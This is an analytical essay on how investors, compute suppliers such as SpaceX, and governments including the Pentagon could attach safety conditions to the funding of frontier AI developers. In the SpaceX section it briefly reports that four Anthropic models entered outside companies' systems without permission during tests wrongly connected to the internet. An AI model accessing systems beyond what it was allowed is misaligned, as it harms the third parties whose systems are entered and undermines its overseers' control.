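The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026) points out that OpenAI spends much of Amazon's and Nvidia's investment on those companies' cloud services and chips. If either company enforced a condition that stopped a training run, it might lose sales as well as part of the value of its OpenAI shares. But OpenAI expected to use up $665 billion by 2030 and to have no positive cash flow before then, so it will probably have to raise money from investors several more times.

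### Anthropic's cash and its listing

Anthropic depends much less on its next investor. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Zvi's reading of its S-1. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It also reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the same period, but about $72 billion of this came from accounting charges, because the notes it had issued to raise money convert into shares and became more costly on paper as the company's value rose.

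On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list on the stock market. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares closed their first day 17.1% above the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares. Anthropic raised about $79 billion before fees from the shares it sold itself, based on the share count in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) and the price of $83 each. With its June holdings, the total is roughly $210 billion.

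Even Google, which seems to have the most money left to withhold, probably could not constrain Anthropic much by withholding it. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, $10 billion immediately and $30 billion contingent on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose Google still owed all $30 billion when the listing closed, one of the milestones was a safety review, and Anthropic failed it. Anthropic would miss out on a sum equal to about a seventh of the cash it already had. It could probably replace the money, since investors had asked for several times as many shares as were on offer.

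Google and Amazon each own about a tenth of Anthropic, and Google's contract caps its stake at 15%. As non-voting investors, they can only complain or sell. Selling takes no cash from Anthropic, though a lower share price would make later fundraising more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, which may be harder to replace than their money.

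Anthropic could need investors again. It owes more than $70 billion for compute over the next 12 months, according to its prospectus, and more than $450 billion by 2030. Much of this would have to come from sales, which were running at $81 billion a year in October, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). If growth stalled for a couple of years, a funding condition that Anthropic could ignore today might begin to constrain it.

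### How investors priced the slowdown pledges

On 12 September 2026, two months before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed the same day. If investors thought safety would cost them a lot of money, the two companies' expected values should have fallen.

*三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！社区热议*, by 张 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that contracts linked to Anthropic's value on the trading platform Hyperliquid fell 2.8% at first, and those linked to OpenAI's fell 7%. A 2.8% fall from the $2 trillion that investors then expected Anthropic to be worth would be $56 billion. One platform's weekend prices are weak evidence, and OpenAI's fall also reflects Altman's announcement that day that the company would not list in 2026.

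A much larger fall came in October, when some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The Business Times' *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown* attributes the cut to disappointing sales. Revenue had grown by 45% in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second. Estimates dropped again in November after technology shares fell, but the offering then sold above its planned price range. So investors reacted far more strongly to slower sales than to the promise of slower research.

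Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an investor in both companies, had predicted that the listing would go ahead because "the market knows how to price risk", according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Investors may also have seen little risk. On Zvi's reading, Anthropic's S-1 commits the company to slowing down only if the rest of the industry does too, and investors who doubted this would happen had no reason to mark the shares down. The small reaction therefore doesn't show how they would treat a developer that stopped a profitable training run on its own.

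Customers may have been more nervous than shareholders. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* described unease among start-ups that use the companies' models. If a pause reduced a developer's sales, investors would care, even if the pledge had not worried them.

Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's listing may not show a developer putting safety before money. He called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public because of the work needed on safety. But in August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already told employees to expect a listing in 2027, and said that the $122 billion round "gives us flexibility", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Amazon had also paid its last instalment by then. Had the $35 billion still depended on a listing, a postponement for safety reasons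 could have delayed the money by a year or more. Nothing suggests that OpenAI timed the announcement around the payment, but a funding condition tied to a listing can clearly raise the financial cost of caution.

### Why investors have not asked

| Who set the condition | What was at stake | What OpenAI had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, 2025 | $10 billion | Restructure by the end of the year | OpenAI finished in October |
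| Attorneys general, 2025 | Consent to the restructuring | Keep nonprofit control and safety oversight | OpenAI agreed |
| Nvidia, 2025 plan | Up to $100 billion | Bring new data centres into use | Nvidia invested $30 billion instead |
| Amazon, 2026 | $35 billion | List its shares or reach a secret milestone | Amazon paid without a listing |

An optimist could conclude from this record that conditions work and that investors simply haven't asked for safety. OpenAI reorganised before a deadline with $10 billion at stake, and it accepted safety terms to get its restructuring approved. SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit kept control. The contracts already contain certificates, closing conditions and court remedies, so a safety term would need no new legal mechanisms. Investors also did not seem to mind the slowdown pledges much.

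A pessimist would reply that investors haven't asked for safety conditions because they profit from speed, and that they would trade away any they had. SoftBank rewarded a quick restructuring, and Nvidia planned to reward quick construction. Amazon paid $35 billion while the listing was still at least months away. In November 2023, investors used what influence they had to bring back the chief executive.

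The pessimist better explains how investors have behaved so far. The attorneys general succeeded partly because OpenAI could not easily replace them, whereas a developer can often replace a demanding investor. The officials also gained nothing from a faster release. But the optimist is right that developers accept safety terms when they badly need something they cannot get elsewhere.

Investors who own parts of both companies might be more willing to enforce a safety condition on OpenAI than investors in OpenAI alone. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Sequoia Capital and Altimeter have backed or planned to back both companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors*. If a safety condition delayed OpenAI and customers moved to Anthropic, such an investor would recover part of its loss through its Anthropic shares.

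But developers worry that shared investors will pass secrets to a rival. OpenAI gives certain financial data only to backers above a certain size, and a useful safety review would need far more sensitive information. An independent reviewer who told investors only whether OpenAI had passed would reduce this problem. Other investors could also weaken the condition by offering money without it. Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures, which have chosen to back OpenAI and not Anthropic, could do this, but they could not easily replace Amazon's $50 billion. A condition set by the few largest investors would therefore be most likely to work.

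OpenAI's next funding round gives investors a better chance to set conditions than anything Anthropic is likely to offer soon. In October 2026 OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers, and it still expected years of heavy spending. A large investor could have asked for an outside review before paying each later instalment, but might have had to accept a higher share price in return.

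## Compute suppliers' power over AI developers

A company that rents chips to an AI developer could in principle cut off access halfway through a training run, or while the developer's staff are using a new model internally. A condition on new funding may not constrain the developer at either point, because an investor can't take back a tranche it has already paid. After delivery, a company that sells chips outright can only refuse further orders.

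Compute is also slower to replace than money. A new data centre needs land, electricity and chips, which the manufacturer may have already promised to other buyers. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the earlier formula, s (the share of a resource's value that the developer could replace) is therefore low just after a supplier cuts the developer off and rises as new capacity comes into use.

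Cloud providers have cut off customers over their conduct. In January 2021 Amazon suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove violent posts, and Parler was offline for about a month. Amazon relied on its acceptable use policy, a set of rules that cloud contracts often include. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has such a policy among the exhibits to its contract with Meta, and a safety condition could go there too. But Parler was a tiny customer, so Amazon lost almost nothing by enforcing its rules.

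### SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic ran short of compute in early 2026. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers were running into usage limits. In May the company agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which could deliver the capacity within a month.

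SpaceX was an unlikely supplier because it had bought xAI, Musk's AI company, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Musk had also publicly called Anthropic evil. But xAI had moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, so its older site was available. On 20 May Anthropic announced that it would use part of Colossus 2 as well.

Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies then enlarged the deal several times. By October the maximum total was $120.5 billion, and the monthly price was due to reach about $3.1 billion in December, when Anthropic expected to have all the capacity, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). For comparison,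 Anthropic spent about $1.9 billion a month on compute from all its suppliers in the second quarter.

The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's first prospectus mentioned only the notice period. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported that Musk then wrote on X that the deal was a 180-day lease, and that SpaceX amended the prospectus to say the right to terminate began after three months. Under the October terms, neither side can give notice on one contract before January 2027 or on the other before March, so SpaceX has no ordinary right to take its chips back in December 2026. The first contract could end in about late April 2027 at the earliest, and the second in about late June.

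### Musk's condition about harm to humanity

Shortly after the deal became public, Musk wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." If that were an enforceable term, it would be the clearest safety condition any supplier has placed on a frontier developer.

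The public evidence suggests that the condition about harm is a statement by Musk and not a term of the contract. The companies' announcement did not include it, and both Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract. The prospectus passage on the agreements, which Willison (2026) reproduced, gives the price and the 90-day exit but no such condition. According to The Tech Portal, Musk later gave a commercial reason for SpaceX's request for a short commitment, which was that SpaceX might need the compute itself.

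Musk also did not define harm to humanity or name anyone to assess it. Simon Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) presumes that Musk would decide himself and calls this a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic. A condition that depends on one competitor's opinion gives a developer little idea of what it must do to comply. Anthropic might respond by staying on good terms with Musk instead of improving its safety work.

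SpaceX hardly needs the clause, because once the fixed periods end it can give ninety days' notice for any reason, including a safety concern. An enforceable clause could let it act faster, which would matter if a model were already doing damage. The ninety-day wait would also give Anthropic a chance to move its most important work elsewhere.

SpaceX does not appear to have used either power. Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice as of mid-November. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that four of its models had entered outside companies' systems without permission during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. SpaceX agreed to changes in the deal that month. On most readings, these incidents fall far short of harming humanity, so the condition would probably not have applied even if it had been in the contract. Careless testing or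 weak security may not meet such a high threshold until it is too late to prevent the harm.

### Whether SpaceX would cut Anthropic off

One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. The share had been 19.5% a quarter earlier. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was $14.58 billion and its net profit $4.4 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), so Anthropic paid it about $5 billion. At the full price, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter. If SpaceX took the chips back and needed three months to find new customers, it would lose that revenue, which is more than twice its third-quarter net profit.

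SpaceX might find new customers faster than that. It already rents capacity to Google and to Reflection AI, another developer, and it could also use the chips for Grok. Because a chip shortage makes customers easier to replace as well as suppliers harder to replace, it can raise w, the chance that the supplier carries out its threat, while also lowering s. If the market for chips weakened, Anthropic would find other capacity more easily and SpaceX would be more eager to keep it as a customer.

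Weakening Anthropic could help Grok, so SpaceX might cut Anthropic off for competitive reasons and call it a safety measure, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. In July 2026 Musk wrote that he would never cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). That promise is no more binding than his statement about humanity, but it makes the earlier threat less believable. In November, replying to an unconfirmed report that the deal would end by mid-2027, he wrote that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

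Anthropic has prepared for the loss of a supplier. Its software can distribute work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. It also rents from smaller companies such as Nscale and Lambda. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide buildings and power while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, which should make it less dependent on suppliers that are also rivals. But losing SpaceX at short notice would still harm Anthropic, since the SpaceX contracts alone will soon cost more than all of its compute did in mid-2026.

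Amazon, Google and Microsoft probably have less freedom than SpaceX to withdraw. Their contracts with Anthropic are mostly non-cancellable unless the other side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Such contracts secure Anthropic's supply of compute, and unless they contain a safety term, the supplier can't withdraw merely because it is worried about a training run. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic still warned in its draft prospectus that these companies' interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

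### OpenAI's move away from Microsoft

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it first invested in 2019, which is why OpenAI had nowhere else to run its models during the 2023 crisis. The two companies also set up a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's prior approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it to The New York Times in 2024. In this case the supplier skipped the safety review, perhaps because it was also using the model to compete with Google.

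OpenAI eventually wanted more compute than Microsoft would provide. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity, which let it match any other supplier's offer. Microsoft gave up that right in the October 2025 restructuring, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. By the end of 2025 OpenAI also had agreements with Oracle, reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, with CoreWeave for up to $22.4 billion, and with Amazon for $38 billion.

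With several large suppliers, OpenAI could probably protect its most important training run if one of them withdrew, by giving up less valuable work. To gain this independence, it made very large purchase commitments. In November 2025, Altman put the company's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. These figures suggest that a developer's headline commitments can be much larger than what it has to pay in the next few years, but they cover different periods, so they don't show a cut of more than half.

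### Cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries

A government could decide when suppliers must withhold compute, instead of leaving the decision to each supplier. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes this. Cloud providers would secure their data centres, keep records of their largest customers, verify what those customers told regulators, and enforce the rules, if necessary by cutting off access. If every provider had to apply the same rules, a developer could not escape them by changing supplier, and no provider would lose business by enforcing them.

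Compute providers already have much of the information needed to identify a large training run, because billing requires them to know who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long. If a customer trains a model on 220,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip averages 40% of its maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second, the run uses about 7 × 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, so the provider could tell that this run was well over that threshold without looking at the customer's data.

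Heim and colleagues argue that providers can also distinguish large-scale training from inference. A training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate and moves data between them in regular patterns, while the load from inference varies with customer demand. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts at tasks, which resembles ordinary use.

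The provider normally cannot see the content of the work, such as the training data, the code and the model's abilities. It can't tell from its bills whether the developer tested for dangerous behaviour or ignored a warning from its own staff. Developers have good reasons to keep this material confidential, especially from a provider that sells competing models. A developer can also split its work between providers, so that none of them knows how much compute it uses in total. Google and SpaceX train models in their own data centres, without an outside provider.

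In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services the next month, but by then the unit seems to have moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. It enforced its terms against a government customer, but only after journalists had told it what to look for.

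Governments have since done little with the proposal, at least for American developers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training the most capable models. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's training promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' use of American chips through the cloud. Apart from the California bill, these measures aimed to keep compute from foreign rivals and criminals, and would not have let a provider refuse chips to OpenAI or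 Anthropic over a safety review.

### Commitments that make slowing down expensive

Compute contracts can also push a developer to move faster. If Anthropic has promised to pay for capacity even if it goes unused, a pause leaves the company with the same bills and possibly less revenue. Readers can use the prospectuses to separate most of the firm obligations from those Anthropic can cancel.

| Anthropic's supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
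|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only after a material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only after a material breach by Microsoft |
| Chip leases linked to Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| **Firm total** | **$430.6 billion** | |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

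The lease figure comes from the September draft that CNA described, and the other figures come from the October prospectus that The Indian Express reported on. In the September draft, the same four firm items came to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the $518 billion total. The remainder was SpaceX's contract, then worth up to $84.5 billion, and at least $20 billion of capacity from AMD.

Larger totals have appeared since, but they measure different things. The New York Times counted $807 billion by including agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. Anthropic's filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, much of it extending as far as 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

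Lenders are financing many of the leased chips. Typically, a new company borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments are meant to repay the loans. In June 2026, a group including Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom sought about $35 billion in debt for one such arrangement, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). In October, three banks and Blackstone financed a second deal worth $63 billion, according to UA.News' summary of Fortune's coverage, *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Anthropic does not borrow this money itself, but it would default on the lease if it stopped paying for the chips.

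Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shares the risk in the October deal. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the chips sell for. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion and the lenders would still be $11 billion short. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion. A supplier in this position has a strong interest in Anthropic's continued growth and little reason to support a long pause.

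Some of the financing terms reward growth. Anthropic may pay part of its lease costs by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, a difference of about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in tranches of $5 billion, each tied to milestones for computing capacity. Suppliers therefore do attach conditions and penalties to a frontier developer's funding, but the known ones penalize slow growth rather than unsafe conduct.

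The cost of a pause depends on what stops. Anthropic would have to pay the $70.7 billion it owes in the year to September 2027, about $5.9 billion a month, even if every chip stood idle. But if it paused only training, it could still use the chips for other work. Anthropic used less than a third of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, and said that demand consistently exceeded what it could supply. It could have sold some of the capacity freed by a pause, at least until customers began to leave for newer models elsewhere.

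Under these commitments, Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month in 2026 to improve its protection against theft. A slowdown lasting years would be much harder to afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. That is more than a year's sales at October's rate, so Anthropic needs to keep growing to cover contracts it has already signed.

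## Governments as customers of AI developers

A government that buys AI models can attach conditions to its contracts, and if a developer refuses them, the government has legal powers that other customers lack. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to stop buying from Anthropic unless the company dropped its limits on military use. The dispute is a direct test of whether the threat of losing public money changes a frontier developer's policies, but it can't show how a developer would respond to a safety condition, because the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.

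### The Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The usage policy for these agencies allowed some things that Anthropic's commercial policy did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model that the Pentagon had installed.

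That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

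In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it or be designated a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

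### The designation and the court rulings

The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| Measure | What it closed to Anthropic | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
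| Trump's order | All federal agencies | District court ruled against agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban | All business with military contractors, even if unrelated to defence | District court found it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2010 defence law | Contracts for national security systems | District court found it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Pentagon work, including contractors' use of Claude in that work | Appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

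In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first three measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, one of them had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

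The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

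On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

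Lin's distinction between a government's powers as a customer and its powers as a ruler is the most useful part of her ruling for funding conditions in general. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Courts also give a government more leeway when it ends a contract or declines to award one, although it still can't do so simply to silence a critic. Barring other companies from unrelated business with Anthropic went well beyond a customer's powers.

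### The effect on Anthropic

The contract itself was too small to put much pressure on Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, 2026). Quarterly revenue had reached $16.96 billion by the third quarter of 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026), so the contract's full $200 million was little more than one day's sales. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports, citing the prospectus, that all government contracts combined bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

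The wider measures put much more revenue at risk. Anthropic estimated that, if they stood, they would at least halve its revenue from defence contractors and related clients and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

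Any damage is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Growth slowed in the third quarter, but the appeals court's ruling can't explain much of that because it came only five days before the quarter ended. Lin warned that results from after her March injunction are weak evidence of what the full set of measures would have done.

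They are better evidence about losing the Pentagon alone, because the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, which it later upheld. Still, it is unclear how much of the $200 million Anthropic lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers argued in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place.

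The Pentagon obtained most of the policy changes it wanted before it made any threats. Anthropic may not have cared much about the restrictions it gave up, so this is only weak evidence that the money influenced it. The threats then failed to remove the last two restrictions. That is good evidence that $200 million was not enough to change a policy Anthropic considered essential, but weaker evidence about the threatened loss of billions, since the company could hope that a court would step in, as Lin did within a month.

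Refusing also had benefits, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend. A developer that lost a contract for refusing a safety test would probably get less public sympathy, so a safety condition might constrain a developer even though this condition did not.

### Why other developers accepted

Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon agreements in 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard in February 2026, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its agreement relied largely on existing law and on technical safeguards that OpenAI would run. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

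Dependence on government income doesn't explain OpenAI's decision very well, because the contract was a tiny share of its revenue too, and an even smaller share of Google's. But OpenAI could gain business from a rival's exclusion, and it may have believed that the law and its own safeguards were enough.

Dependence on the government is a more plausible explanation in xAI's case, because its parent company, SpaceX, told investors that strong relationships with government agencies are critical to its business. SpaceX launches satellites and astronauts for the government, so it could lose far more than one AI contract in a dispute. But Musk might have accepted the terms even without that dependence.

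The other developers' willingness also strengthened the Pentagon's position. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. A customer can more easily carry out a threat to leave when competitors are ready to replace the supplier, even if the product has "exquisite capabilities", as Hegseth said of Claude.

### The June export order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled them for all customers, including those in the United States. It restored them on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions.

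Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon for months and then refused its terms. It complied with the Commerce Department's order, although this may have cost more than the Pentagon contract was worth. Its sales averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the withdrawal reduced them by a tenth over those 19 days, Anthropic lost about $240 million in sales.

A company can lawfully turn down a contract, but wilfully breaking US export law is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. Anthropic could easily give up the Pentagon's money because it had cash and other customers, but these would not exempt it from export law.

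The two cases differ in other ways. The Pentagon wanted a lasting change to a policy that Anthropic connected with its founding purpose, whereas the export restrictions took two products off the market for less than three weeks. If the restrictions had been permanent, Anthropic might have fought them in court, as it fought the designations. Still, Anthropic would be very unlikely to withdraw its best models from every customer to keep a $200 million contract, so the order's legal force was probably decisive.

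### Safety terms in contracts, grants and bills

Federal buyers already make suppliers pass some checks. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret facility clearance, and it holds security certifications for cloud services. Pentagon staff and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the Pentagon installs it, and a model that fails doesn't get used. These checks cover security and performance in government work, but not how Anthropic trains its models, uses them internally or releases them to everyone else.

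Rules for civilian agencies also place the duties on the agency and apply them to its particular use of the system. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep people in charge of important decisions.

An executive order from July 2025 goes further by requiring contract terms about how the language models themselves behave. Suppliers must provide models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and a supplier that loses its contract for breaking the terms must pay to remove its product. An agency could use the same type of clause to require an outside safety review, although none of these rules makes payment depend on one.

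Governments have less scope to constrain frontier developers through grants than through purchases, because these developers barely depend on grants. One prominent grant condition discourages states from regulating AI. In December 2025, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considers too burdensome.

The main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 rely on legal powers over dangerous models rather than on conditions attached to public money or compute. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would ban developers from deploying their most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Developers that broke the rule would be fined at least $1 million a day. Congress could instead make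 the same tests a condition of federal contracts, but a company as large as Anthropic could then give up the contracts and skip the tests.

### Procurement as a safety lever

Supporters of using government purchases to improve safety can argue that a contract has more influence than its value suggests, because a government's judgement of a company also affects its reputation with other customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that official attitudes could damage its relationships with commercial customers and partners, and the worried calls it received in March suggest that this was more than a routine warning.

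Exclusion can also extend to the government's contractors. Under the designation that the appeals court upheld, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. If the government instead excluded models that had failed a safety review, every contractor would have a reason to choose a developer whose model had passed. A developer whose model failed would then risk losing sales to those contractors as well as to the government.

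Government purchasing requirements sometimes become the standard for a whole industry. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for low power use, and manufacturers soon adopted it widely. The standard spread easily because compliance was cheap and manufacturers had little reason to make a separate, less efficient machine for other customers. An AI developer can more easily offer the government a separate product. Anthropic already provides special versions of Claude for national security agencies, so it could meet strict conditions on those versions without changing its other models.

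The government may also need a developer's product too much to stop buying it. In April 2026, within two months of Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, White House officials were discussing collaboration with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it. A developer that expects the government to keep needing its product has less reason to fear exclusion.

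The greatest objection to letting governments exclude unsafe developers is that officials could misuse the power for political ends. Seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties told the appeals court that its ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour. They also warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This power could therefore make developers less safe if the officials using it wanted fewer restrictions.

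Defending the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military can't rely on a supplier of critical technology that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a fair reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to bar the first from work unrelated to defence.

Published criteria, a hearing before exclusion and an independent reviewer would make misuse harder, but would not make a small customer more important to the developer. Procurement conditions are therefore likely to have the most influence over companies such as SpaceX, which depend on the government for other business, and the least over developers that sell mainly to private customers.

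## Compute budgets that developers set for themselves

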